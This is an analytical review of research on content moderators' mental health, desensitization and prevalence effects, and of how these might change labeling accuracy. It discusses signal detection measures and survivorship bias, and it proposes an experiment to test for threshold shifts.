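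Poor sleep and emotional exhaustion probably cause the same kind of lapses as a long shift. Alcohol and medication may also cause errors, though the usual argument omits them. Abdelkadir and colleagues found that 28% of the African moderators they surveyed were using drugs or medication to deal with their mental health, and some sedatives slow people down.

Some symptoms could improve detection. Gonzalez and Matias also describe moderators who became hypervigilant around children. Such a moderator might have a lower threshold for flagging content, and so catch signs of abuse that a calmer colleague would miss but also flag innocent family photographs. If a colleague's avoidance led to extra misses in the same week, the team's overall figures could look normal.

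### How many labelers are distressed

Estimates depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how. For *I've Seen Enough*, psychologists at the University of Washington surveyed the 166 international moderators, who worked for contractors in countries such as India and the Philippines. They also assessed 45 people in the Seattle area, of whom 19 were moderators and 26 were data labelers or technical support staff who had no reason to expect upsetting material at work. Both groups answered questionnaires, and the Seattle group also had clinical interviews.

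| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US data labelers and tech support (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Marked physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| Current PTSD, interview | – | 5.3% | 0% |
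| Current mood disorder, interview | – | 15.8% | 0% |

"Probable" means a person scored above a cutoff on a questionnaire. In the interviews, only one of the 19 US moderators met the criteria for current post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), although five had scored above the cutoff. The two Seattle groups did not differ significantly on the PTSD and depression questionnaires. Data labelers and support staff also have stressful jobs, and the team notes that customer support may not be an ideal comparison.

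Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as 1.5 standard deviations more severe than the other workers', though still below the level of clinical concern. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because interviewers rated PTSD symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which can include work-related exposure to graphic material. All 19 moderators had such a trauma, but only one of the 26 other workers did. This scoring rule does not affect the difference in mood disorders, but that difference was three people against none, and it had disappeared three months later.

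*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reported milder results from a survey answered by 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. On the CORE-10, a ten-question scale of general distress, about 24% of the moderators had moderate to severe distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. In earlier research by Spence's group, which relied on an anonymous online sample, the figures were 35% and 48%. The company survey reached most of the workforce, so moderators with the worst experiences were less likely to be overrepresented. But the two studies also covered different companies and countries, and moderators may be more guarded when their employer passes on the survey link.

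The average CORE-10 score in the company was 10.7, slightly above the 9.9 that Abdelkadir and colleagues give for the general population. The 134 African moderators in their study averaged 21.9, and 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. The team recruited them by sending flyers to moderators' online groups, which may have attracted people with a grievance, so the true average for the region could be lower. Even so, a gap of 11 points is too wide to treat moderators as one population with the same level of distress. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that tested psychological scales in related occupations and found serious gaps in the evidence that these scales work in the regions where much of the moderation is done.

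### What the distress depends on

If the material causes the distress, people who see more of it should have more symptoms. Spence and DeMarco found this only for daily exposure. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. The two less exposed groups hardly differed from each other. Abdelkadir and colleagues measured exposure on a seven-step scale and found that distress rose by 0.9 points per step, or 5.4 points between the lowest and highest steps, a similar gap in a quite different group of moderators.

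In *I've Seen Enough*, the number of hours moderators spent viewing distressing material each day did not predict PTSD or depression. Most saw such material for four hours a day or less, perhaps because employers limit it, and this narrow range would make an effect hard to find. Negative automatic thoughts, such as "I feel like I am up against the world", were the strongest predictor in both samples, but a strong correlation with depression is not surprising because a list of negative thoughts overlaps with its symptoms. Stress in daily life and avoidant coping also predicted symptoms fairly consistently, and a poor workplace culture was associated with more depression. The study did not assess anyone before they started moderating, so some people may already have had these problems.

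Some of moderators' distress has little to do with the content they review. African moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues about work permits that had expired while their employer delayed the renewal. One said his heart would fail whenever he saw a police officer. If such worry distracts moderators, they may label spam less accurately as well as graphic content, and reducing their exposure to graphic content wouldn't help much.

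Experiments can separate the effects of the material from those of the rest of the job, at least over a short period. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, simulated moderation raised participants' anxiety and negative mood whether or not the researchers had blurred or greyed the images. A single session can therefore upset people, but a brief rise in anxiety is much less severe than PTSD.

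*The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) reports three experiments from Flinders University in Australia on whether having to think about what an image means makes the experience worse for labelers. In the first two, with 222 and 225 participants, people judged either the content or the composition of negative images. Those who judged content in the first experiment had fewer intrusive memories and rated them as less unwanted and less intense, but the groups did not differ in the second. In the third, 221 people either judged the content or only looked, and negative mood rose more in those who only looked. The researchers conclude that decisions about content do not contribute to the harm.

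The result matters for accuracy because labelers have to work out what they are looking at before they can apply a policy. These experiments found no increase in intrusions from that kind of thinking, and so no conflict between careful labeling and the health of staff. They don't show whether a conflict would appear after months of work.

### The missing accuracy scores

None of the surveys of working moderators compared symptoms with labeling accuracy. Two further studies followed moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that sells moderation services. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked people who took part in the company's resilience training. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* (de Villa, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) tested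 whether applicants' answers to a questionnaire could predict their wellbeing after the company hired them.

| Study | Employer of the authors | Moderators | Information about performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I've Seen Enough* | University of Washington | 166 abroad, 19 in the US | None |
| Spence and DeMarco | Middlesex University | 160 | A third said wellbeing services made them more productive |
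| Abdelkadir and colleagues | Universities and research institutes, one independent researcher | 134 | None |
| Savio and colleagues | TaskUs | 311 | None |
| de Villa and colleagues | TaskUs, with one author at Florida State University | 336 | None |

Spence and DeMarco's survey comes closest of the five studies to measuring job performance, through its productivity question. But the answers record people's opinions of a service, and someone can be more productive without being more accurate. The Flinders team measured intrusive memories, anxiety and mood, which don't show whether a person would have chosen the right label.

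Two of the surveys also excluded people who seemed to have answered carelessly. The University of Washington team removed 15 international respondents who had failed at least two attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. Abdelkadir and colleagues removed 14 who had finished in under five minutes. These rules are sensible because careless answers would distort the symptom scores, but if distress makes people inattentive, the surveys may have lost some of the respondents whose attention it affected most.

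A comparison between distressed and calm moderators would also need to account for differences that existed before they started the job. De Villa and colleagues' hiring questionnaire has a rumination scale that includes the statements "I get distracted by my thoughts" and "I become easily overwhelmed when provided too many tasks". Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on this scale later had burnout scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher. An easily distracted person might mislabel more items and also become more distressed, even if the distress had no effect on the labels.

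### Evidence from other kinds of work

Without direct evidence on labelers, the best guide is research on stress, PTSD and burnout in other people. Meta-analyses of this research have found at most moderate effects on the abilities a labeler is likely to need.

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled experiments that tested people's thinking after putting them under acute stress. Stress lowered working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules or tasks, by about 0.3. It also made people worse at ignoring distractions but better at stopping themselves from making an automatic response. A labeler under stress might lose track of a long policy but be less likely to click "approve" out of habit.

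In laboratory stress experiments, volunteers usually give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in ice water, then take the test soon afterward. Moderators face many smaller shocks over a day, mixed with dull items, and they know their policy much better than a volunteer knows a laboratory task. Practice may protect them, or months of exposure may harm them more than any single session would.

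The effects are larger for PTSD. In *A quantitative meta-analysis of neurocognitive functioning in posttraumatic stress disorder* (2015), Scott and colleagues combined 60 studies with 4,108 participants. People with PTSD scored 0.62 standard deviations lower than comparison groups on verbal learning, 0.59 lower on processing speed and 0.50 lower on attention and working memory. A deficit of 0.50 puts the average person with PTSD below about 69% of the comparison group. Slow processing could especially hinder a labeler who has 15 to 20 seconds per item.

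These figures come from people with PTSD, whereas most moderators with "probable PTSD" have only a questionnaire score. If the 26% above the cutoff all had an attention deficit of 0.50 standard deviations, the workforce average would fall by 0.13. If only the 5% who met the criteria in interviews had that deficit, it would fall by 0.03. Scott and colleagues also found larger deficits in people who were seeking treatment, and differences in IQ between the groups affected the results. Some people with PTSD may have had weaker scores before their trauma, so the gap could overstate how much the disorder changes attention. Nobody has measured how closely such tests predict labeling accuracy.

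Burnout research is more relevant here because it measures job performance. In *Is there a relationship between burnout and objective performance?* (2006), Taris reviewed 16 studies that did not rely on workers' self-ratings. Emotional exhaustion correlated at −0.22 with performance of core duties, −0.19 with helpful behavior beyond those duties, and −0.55 with customer satisfaction.

A correlation of −0.22 means differences in exhaustion account for about 5% of the variation in performance. Suppose moderators' audit scores typically vary by two percentage points around 95%. A moderator one standard deviation more exhausted than average would then score about 0.4 points lower, which is six or seven extra errors in 1,500 items. A manager would struggle to notice that in one person's weekly audit, but across thousands of moderators it would add up to many wrong labels. The correlation doesn't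 show that exhaustion causes poor work, since repeatedly missing targets may itself exhaust people. Nurses' and teachers' duties also differ from reviewing a queue of content, and the strong result for customer satisfaction hardly applies to moderators, who never meet customers.

These findings make a small average loss of accuracy plausible, with larger losses in a minority who are seriously ill. It is unclear whether the additional errors would be misses or false alarms.

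### Graphic items and ambiguous ones

For *Perceptions and Experiences of Severe Content in Content Moderation Teams*, researchers at TaskUs interviewed 34 of the company's moderators in the United States and the Philippines and surveyed 166 support staff, such as team leaders and mental health professionals. According to TaskUs, the moderators did not report significant harm to their mental health or job performance from graphic content. They said it was distressing, especially at first, but that they had adapted and usually knew what to do because the policies were clear.

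The moderators had more trouble with material they considered moderately severe, such as politics, bullying and attacks on religion or race. The guidelines for these items were less detailed, so moderators had to interpret more, which took time they didn't have. They described rushing and then getting lower accuracy and quality scores. Some preferred graphic content because it was easier to judge. In a later book chapter, TaskUs researchers again linked vague policies and fragmented workflows to moderators' health and performance.

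TaskUs has an interest in this conclusion because it sells moderation services and attributes the lack of reported harm to its own wellness program. Interviewees may have been reluctant to tell their employer that the work was making them ill or careless. The support staff were also employees. In a conference summary of the study, Savio describes its subject as the "perceived impact" of content severity on wellbeing and job accuracy. Interviews can measure that perception, but they can't show how many errors moderators made on each type of item.

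The account is plausible, and it agrees with what Chatterjee's team saw in India, where moderators under time pressure left the complicated items. But it is also compatible with the idea that distress causes errors. Graphic items might cause the distress while the errors appear on the ambiguous items that follow, because even a distressed labeler can easily recognize an obvious violation.

Signal detection theory shows how distress could cause more errors on subtle items than on graphic ones. Suppose a video of a killing typically gives a labeler an impression of harm three standard deviations above her cutoff, while a veiled insult gives an impression only half a standard deviation above it. She will miss about 0.1% of the killings and 31% of the insults. If distress makes her impressions 25% more variable, she will miss about 0.8% of the killings and 34% of the insults. That is three or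 four more misses per hundred insults, but less than one more per hundred killings. She could sincerely tell an interviewer that graphic content did not affect her accuracy, since she would have no way of knowing that it had affected her judgment of the other items.

Looking away would instead cause extra misses on the graphic videos themselves. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to score the same moderators on clear and ambiguous items and know what each person had seen beforehand. They would also need to keep the time per item constant, because rushed moderators would make most of their extra mistakes on ambiguous items too.

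### When the worst-affected workers leave

Even a careful comparison of distress and accuracy among current moderators could miss an effect if the most distressed people had already quit. Suppose 20 members of a team of 100 are seriously distressed and agree with the auditor on 88% of items, while the other 80 agree on 95%. The team's average is 93.6%. If 15 of the distressed moderators leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to 94.6%, although nobody has become more accurate. Only five of the remaining 85 would be seriously distressed, too few for a reliable comparison.

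Savio and colleagues' data show how this can distort estimates of distress. All 311 moderators in their study completed surveys in their first three months at TaskUs and again after five to ten months, but only 131 had a survey from months 11 to 16. Both scales run from 10 to 50, and higher scores are worse. The averages for the 180 moderators without a third survey can be calculated from the published figures for the other groups.

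| | Months 0–3 | Months 5–10 | Months 11–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout, everyone with a survey | 17.5 | 18.7 | 18.0 |
| Burnout, the 131 with all three surveys | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Burnout, the 180 without a third survey | 18.0 | 19.4 | – |
| Secondary trauma, everyone with a survey | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| Secondary trauma, the 131 with all three surveys | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Secondary trauma, the 180 without a third survey | 21.8 | 22.3 | – |

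Among the 131 people who completed all three surveys, burnout never recovers. The average for everyone who answered rises and then partly recovers, but the recovery appears because the 180 others, who had higher scores from the beginning, drop out of the average. The differences are small, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Not all of the missing people left, since some had joined too late for a third survey and others may have ignored it. Savio and colleagues acknowledge that survival bias may have affected the results. They had no control group, so the study also can't show that the training kept secondary trauma stable.

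De Villa and colleagues found that moderators who had been at TaskUs longer reported less secondary trauma, and they suggest that the company's wellness support may have helped. The same trend could appear if more traumatized moderators tended to leave sooner. The study covered only people the company had hired, not applicants it had turned down, and a statistical test showed that surveys were not missing completely at random.

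Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited both current and former moderators. Among those who had worked on TikTok, the 34 former moderators averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10 and the 44 current ones averaged 17.2, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The paper also gives 21.1 as the average for all 78, which is inconsistent with the two group averages. The most distressed moderators may have been more likely to quit, and leaving may also have made their distress worse. Former moderators with another job scored about four points lower than those without one, so unemployment may explain part of the gap. A survey of only current moderators would have found less distress.

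Employers who dismiss moderators for missing an accuracy target can also make distress seem harmless to accuracy, because the distressed moderators who remain are those whose labels stayed accurate. Similarly, in the Mechanical Turk experiment by Hata and colleagues, most workers whose visible score fell below the strict pass mark stopped working. But the labels people produced before they left remain in the dataset, and a developer may train a classifier on them years later.

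Following each moderator from the first shift to the last would avoid most of these difficulties, and a large employer already has much of the data. With the moderators' consent, De Villa and colleagues matched applicants' questionnaires with later wellbeing surveys. They could in principle have added audit scores. Moderators would need a good reason to agree, and those who feared losing their jobs over a bad score might hide their symptoms. Savio and colleagues promised participants that their answers would not affect their employment or performance targets.

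## Desensitization and the judgment of severity

Distress and exhaustion can persist or get worse with time in the job, but many moderators also describe feeling little when they watch videos that would once have shocked them. "Desensitized" can refer to what a person feels, how bad she says an item is, or which items she flags, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another.

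### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway jumps at the first trains and hardly notices them a week later, though her hearing is as good as before. The response usually returns after a long enough break. It can also return at once if the stimulus changes, such as when a train sounds its horn. That would not happen if she had stopped reacting because she was tired.

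Reactions to other people's pain can habituate too. Preis, Kröner-Herwig and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Correlates of Empathy with Pain Show Habituation Effects*, showed 62 people pictures of hands, some under painful pressure, over 128 trials. Their brains' response to the painful pictures weakened with repetition.

The effect of years of exposure is less clear. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Time Exposure to Violent Video Games Does Not Show Desensitization*, scanned 18 people who played violent video games and 17 who did not while they looked at painful and painless scenes. The two groups' brain responses did not differ significantly, and the team concluded that the desensitizing effect of such games was overrated. But a study with groups of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.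 Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, cite research in which playing violent games did weaken people's heart-rate and skin responses to real violence.

A moderator can become desensitized through habituation, but also by detaching herself on purpose or coming to believe that a certain kind of language is normal.

### Reaction, severity rating and threshold

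| What changes | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional or bodily reaction | Heart rate, skin conductance, mood questionnaires | A moderator's pulse no longer rises at a video of a killing |
| Severity rating | A scale, such as 1 to 7 | She gives an insult a 3 that she would once have given a 5 |
| Threshold for applying a rule | Criterion c, from her labels on items with reference labels | She approves an insult that she would once have removed |

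A moderator's emotional reaction to harmful content can weaken without changing her threshold for what violates a policy. Suppose a policy bans any video that shows a severed body part. A moderator who has seen hundreds of these videos may feel nothing at the next one, but she can still recognize the violation because the rule doesn't depend on how she feels. The moderators whom TaskUs interviewed similarly said that they had adapted to graphic content and usually knew what to do with it.

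Suppose the policy bans comments that are "seriously hateful" toward a religion. The text of a comment doesn't settle whether it is hateful enough to count, so the labeler has to rely on her own impression, which may depend partly on how shocked she feels when she reads it. If that shock fades, a comment that was just over the line may seem mild enough to allow. Many real rules require both observation and judgment. For example, to apply a ban on showing injuries for the viewer's enjoyment, the labeler has to spot an injury, which is easy, and then judge the purpose of the video, which is harder.

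A moderator's severity ratings can also change while her threshold for removing content stays the same. After seeing extreme content, she may reserve the top of the scale for it and rate an ordinary slur 3 instead of 5, yet still remove the slur because the policy lists it. In an experiment, HateBuffer, a tool that softens hateful comments before people judge them, lowered severity ratings without making moderation less accurate.

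Labels alone can't show whether harmful content has started to seem milder to a labeler or whether she has raised her cutoff for labeling it harmful. If every comment seemed 0.43 standard deviations milder to the hypothetical labeler in the first section, she would produce the same table of hits and misses as if she had raised her cutoff by 0.43. Either change would move her c from 0.18 to 0.61. A separate severity rating helps to tell the two apart, though it can also fall because the labeler's rating scale has stretched, even if the comments seem as severe to her as before. The distinction hardly matters when the severity rating is itself the label and there is no rule to apply, because a lower rating is already a different label.

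### Experiments on exposure to hate speech

The main experiments come from a University of Warsaw group that includes the psychologist Michał Bilewicz. The participants were not labelers and were not asked to apply a policy.

*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) combines two surveys with a laboratory experiment. In the experiment, as The Journalist's Resource (2017) describes it, 39 Polish undergraduates read hateful comments in an online forum and 36 read harmless ones, although the paper's abstract counts 76 participants. Both groups then answered whether they would accept members of minorities in their lives, for example as neighbors, and rated how offensive the hateful comments were. The students who had already read the hateful comments found them significantly less offensive and were more prejudiced.

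Neither the abstract nor The Journalist's Resource gives the size of the difference. With groups of 39 and 36, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level reaches significance only if the groups differ by at least 0.46 standard deviations, so the observed difference was probably moderate or large. But small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate the true effect.

The design has another weakness for studying labelers. The students in the exposed group rated comments they had read a few minutes earlier, while the others read them for the first time. Perhaps the repeated comments had only lost their surprise, and a new insult would have seemed as offensive as ever. Moderators rarely see the same comment twice in ten minutes, so they need to know whether the effect extends to insults they haven't seen.

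The group tested that in later experiments. In *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (2026), Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska studied slurs that gay people use for themselves. Petrova (2026) reports in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* that 489 heterosexual adults listened to short recordings, believing they were testing audio software. Some heard neutral statements about gay people. Others heard an anti-gay slur, and the team told half of these listeners that the recording came from a pride parade and half that it came from an unspecified public gathering. Everyone then rated new recordings of anti-gay hate speech.

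Conservative and moderate listeners who had heard the slur in the pride setting rated the new recordings as less offensive than did listeners who had heard neutral statements. The effect was not significant among liberals. A second experiment with 242 conservatives confirmed the result, though Petrova's account gives no effect sizes for either experiment. If the same holds for labelers, a group that starts out in agreement could come to disagree as some members' thresholds rise and others' stay the same.

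The third experiment, with 181 gay participants, measured mood instead of habituation. Slurs lowered their mood by about the same amount in both settings. A slur may therefore be nearly as upsetting to a labeler from the targeted group even when the context makes it acceptable under the policy.

Researchers disagree on why ratings fall, and the cause determines whether the result should apply to labelers. In their survey of 682 adolescents, Soral and colleagues found that lower sensitivity to hate speech, rather than a weaker sense of social norms, explained the link between exposure and prejudice. If repetition alone reduces sensitivity, moderators should be among the people most desensitized to hate speech. Puchała's team instead thinks the pride setting led listeners to believe that such language was generally acceptable. An earlier study, *Media of Contempt* (Soral, Liu and Bilewicz,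 2020), also found that frequent social media users saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal than people who got their news from traditional media did. Moderators get the opposite signal because their employer pays them to remove these comments, so if beliefs about norms drive the effect, it should be weaker in a moderation queue.

### What the brain-imaging experiment found

Pluta and colleagues, another team that included Bilewicz and Soral, studied the reaction itself. They randomly assigned 30 young Polish adults to two groups of 15. In a brain scanner, one group read 30 comments hostile to Arab and Muslim migrants, each shown twice, for about 15 minutes in total. The other group read comments about politics and the economy that were also mildly negative to offensive, so the groups differed mainly in whom the comments attacked. Between batches of comments, participants read short stories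 about Polish and Arab men, some of whom were in physical pain, and rated their empathy for each man from 1 to 4.

After hateful comments, the right temporoparietal junction, a region that researchers link to understanding other people's thoughts, responded less to painful stories than to painless ones (d = −0.81). After the other comments, there was hardly any difference (d = −0.08). The results were similar whether the man in the story was Polish or Arab. Pluta and colleagues conclude that hate speech causes a general numbing that extends beyond the people it targets. A moderator in a hate speech queue might also judge the bullying of a classmate less well, though the experiment tested nothing close to this.

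The paper reports a partial eta squared (a measure of explained variance) of 0.034 for the interaction between comments and stories. But the value calculated from the reported test statistic, F = 9.75 with 1 and 28 degrees of freedom, is 9.75 / (9.75 + 28), or 0.26. The smaller number may be a different version of the measure, so it may not be comparable with values from other studies.

The participants' own ratings changed less clearly. Average empathy for men in pain was 3.23 after hateful comments and 3.55 after other comments, a gap of roughly 0.46 standard deviations that was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). With 15 people in each group, the gap would have had to be about 0.75 standard deviations to reach significance. The results are therefore consistent with a change in brain response but not in ratings, and also with a moderate change in both.

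The insula and the anterior cingulate, which respond when people share someone else's pain, reacted more to the painful stories in both groups, and the kind of comments made no significant difference there. *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties* explains that theories of empathy separate feeling another person's emotion from understanding it. On that division, the hateful comments affected understanding but not feeling, and labelers need understanding to recognize veiled insults. That would be worse for accuracy than ordinary numbness. However, the team never checked whether participants understood the stories less well, and inferring a mental ability from activity in one region is risky. Pluta and colleagues also don't know how long the effect lasts.

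### Surveys that come closer to thresholds

Meerson, Koban and Matthes of the University of Vienna surveyed Austrians aged 16 and over in the summer of 2023 and again that autumn about their support for content moderation, which is closer to a labeling decision. According to Barr's summary for the university, people who had seen more incivility, such as vulgar language, were less in favor of moderating it, but support for acting against intolerance and threats stayed strong regardless of how much people had seen.

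This matches the idea that thresholds move most where the boundary is a matter of taste. However, threats are usually more dangerous than rudeness as well as easier to recognize, so people may stay alarmed by them for longer. A labeler can also want a platform to remove less and still apply its existing policy correctly.

Interviews gave similar results. Schmid et al. (2022), in *How social media users perceive different forms of online hate speech*, found that people who used social media more were less indignant about hate speech and perceived less of it. Participants saw direct, prosecutable hate speech as particularly negative, especially in images. If heavy users do notice less, some of their apparent tolerance is a failure to recognize subtle cases, which would lower d′. Heavy users also choose what they look at and who they follow, so neither study can show that exposure changed them.

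### How moderators get used to the material

The closest study of moderators themselves relies on interviews. *Content Moderator Startle Response* (Bharucha, Steiger and colleagues, 2022) examines the startle response, the body's sudden alarm at shocking content, and how it fades. The sample was 78 moderators, 38 in the Philippines who worked for TaskUs and 40 in Estonia who worked for Sutherland, another outsourcing company. All had been in the job for six months or less.

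The team looked at recruitment, training and production, when moderators start on the live queue. In both companies, transparency about the work, understanding of it, and preparedness appeared to help people get used to the content. These findings support telling applicants what they will see and introducing it before they face a full queue. Zevo Health, in a blog post for the moderation industry, adds that moderators get used to provoking content particularly when they stay on the same type of queue.

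The interviews record moderators' accounts of their reactions, without measures of startle or accuracy, so they can't show whether a moderator who stopped flinching also started approving more content. No interviewee had been in the job for a year, and anyone who found the first weeks unbearable may already have left. Bharucha and Steiger had both listed TaskUs as an affiliation in the literature review by Steiger and colleagues, so part of the team had ties to the company that employed about half the interviewees.

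Bharucha and colleagues treat habituation as something employers should encourage, but EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists desensitization and detachment among the job's psychological risks, along with burnout and sleep disorders. It recommends rotating people between sensitive and neutral material. If habituation depends on staying with one type of content, rotation might reduce total exposure but make each return to sensitive material more shocking.

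### Loss of judgment or useful adaptation

PsyPost's *New political psychology research models the epidemic-like spread of hate speech* (2021) describes Bilewicz and Soral's simulation of how hate speech spreads. The simulated people become less sensitive to hate speech as they see more of it, and so less able to identify it. If labelers change in the same way, they should miss more and more harmful items, especially insults that they recognize by imagining how the target would feel. But the simulation assumes that exposure reduces recognition, so it adds no evidence that this happens.

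The opposite view is that a strong reaction makes judgment worse. Sarah Roberts, Stacy Wood and Yvonne Eadon, who interviewed an in-house team at a mid-size platform, write that moderators must use discretion and a mental model of decision trees and changing policy hundreds or thousands of times a day. A distressed moderator has less attention left for the decision tree, and the experiments on acute stress suggest that her working memory would be slightly impaired. Shock may also make beginners remove too much. A surgical video is horrible to someone who has never seen one, but a policy may allow it. If beginners do remove too much, a higher threshold for removal after the first months is an improvement.

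The adaptation view seems more likely for rules about visible features. For rules about how hateful or offensive something is, the Warsaw experiments give some reason to expect the threshold to rise, though their participants had no policy, training or auditor. A moderator who starts letting insults through will usually find out when her audit score drops, and this feedback could keep her threshold in place. The feedback would fail if the auditors had spent just as long with the same material and their thresholds had risen too, because they and the moderator would still agree 95% of the time while both approved more.

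### An experiment that would decide

A company about to hire 200 moderators could randomly assign half of them to review hateful comments and violent videos for six months, and the other half to review spam and scams. Both groups would take the same test before their first shift and then monthly until the end. The test would have two parts, one with rules about visible features and one with a rule about how hateful a comment is. Each part would contain 100 harmful and 100 acceptable items. At the pace of the moderators in India, the 400 items would take about two hours.

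The company would also record skin conductance on some items and ask for severity ratings in a separate block, so that rating an item did not influence its label. The three hypotheses make different predictions about how results from the hateful queue would compare with those from the spam queue.

| Measure | Useful adaptation | Higher bar for harm | Weaker discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Falls | Falls | Falls |
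| Severity rating | Steady or falls | Falls | Harmful and acceptable comments get more similar ratings |
| c, visible features | Steady, or moves toward the best value | Steady | Steady |
| c, hatefulness | Steady, or moves toward the best value | Rises past the best value | May move either way |
| d′, hatefulness | Steady or rises | Steady | Falls |

The best value of c depends on how many false alarms the platform will accept to avoid one miss, and the company would have to choose that number before seeing any results. Otherwise it could describe any rise in the threshold as moderators learning the policy.

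Experts should set the reference labels before the experiment starts, and they should not be people who review such content every day, because their thresholds may have risen already. Each moderator should get the test items in a different random order across the months, so that a harder batch in month four doesn't look like a change in everyone's judgment. The spam queue needs about the same share of violating items as the hateful one, since the mix of items can shift a moderator's threshold even without desensitization.

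The test is big enough to detect modest changes across a group. For a moderator who flags 90% of harmful items and 5% of acceptable ones, one part of one monthly test would give standard errors of about 0.14 on c and 0.27 on d′, too large to judge her individually. Comparing how much two groups of 100 people have changed since their first tests would reduce the standard errors to about 0.03 and 0.05. Real differences in how people change would increase these errors, but a rise in c of 0.43, enough to double the misses in the earlier example, should still be obvious.

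Lapses in attention could produce part of the same pattern, so each test should include a few unmistakable violations that even a desensitized moderator should catch. The company should then retest everyone after two weeks away from the queue. A threshold that rose through habituation should come back down at least partway, while one that moved because the moderator learned the policy better should stay where it is.

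Some moderators will quit before the six months end, and the team should ask them to retake the test as they leave. People in the hateful queue should also be able to switch at any time without losing pay, although the study would then lose some of its most affected participants. The team would have to analyze their scores in the group to which the company first assigned them.

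## How rare and repeated items shift judgment without distress

A labeler's threshold for calling content harmful can shift while she is calm, rested and as easily shocked as on her first day, either because harmful items have become rarer or more common in her queue or because she has seen the same claim before. Most of the evidence comes from students and paid volunteers, though one team has tested the effect of repetition on working moderators. Anyone attributing a change in labels to numbness or fatigue should first check whether the items changed.

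### Rare categories get wider

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 colored dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half came from the blue end. For one group this never changed. For the other, the share of blue dots fell in steps, reaching 6% after the first 350 dots. By the end, students in that group were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The team named this prevalence-induced concept change, where prevalence is the share of items that belong to a category.

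The same thing happened with more complex categories. In one experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and when threatening faces became rare, students began to see neutral ones as threats. In another, 84 students played members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. As unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. This experiment is the closest to moderation because the students read texts of about 25 words, applied a standard that needs interpretation, and pressed one of two buttons.

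Students still widened the category when the team warned them that blue dots would become less common. In a further experiment, the team asked some students to give the same answer if they saw a dot again, and offered some of them a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent participants. The shift appeared in every group, but the bonus offer seems to have reduced it. The regression coefficient that measures the shift was 22.0 for students without special instructions, 27.8 for those asked to be consistent and 15.3 for those also offered money. A sudden drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, going from 6% to 50%, students narrowed the category and rejected dots they had earlier accepted as blue.

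Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, because a question like "Is this face threatening?" has no objectively correct answer. Their experiments show that people's cutoffs moved, but not which cutoff was right. The movement is still a problem for labelers, because a policy should be applied the same way in March as in June.

It is less clear whether people see the items differently or only label them differently. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, which replicated the color result twice, also had people rate how similar the stimuli were without sorting them into categories. Those ratings changed too when 90% of the stimuli came from one category, which suggests that perception shifts. The effect may also be less universal than the original experiments suggest, since *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a conference paper, refers to findings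 that social context affects whether it occurs.

### Rare targets get missed

People searching for something rare, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumor in a scan, often fail to report it when it is there. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested it with dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second. Sixteen licensed drivers reported whether each clip contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

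| | Hazards in 50% of clips | Hazards in 4% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| False alarms | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Threshold c | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.31 | 2.53 |

The drivers could tell hazards from ordinary traffic about equally well in both sessions, but they needed more evidence before reporting a hazard when hazards were rare. Pressing "no hazard" out of habit doesn't explain this, because the effect persisted in another group who could correct each answer. In a further experiment, drivers missed 36.6% of hazards when these appeared in 10% of clips and 56.9% when they appeared in 1%. The second figure is imprecise because each driver saw only five hazards in that session. Half of these drivers had read a warning about the effect and an instruction to look out for rare hazards, but this made no significant difference.

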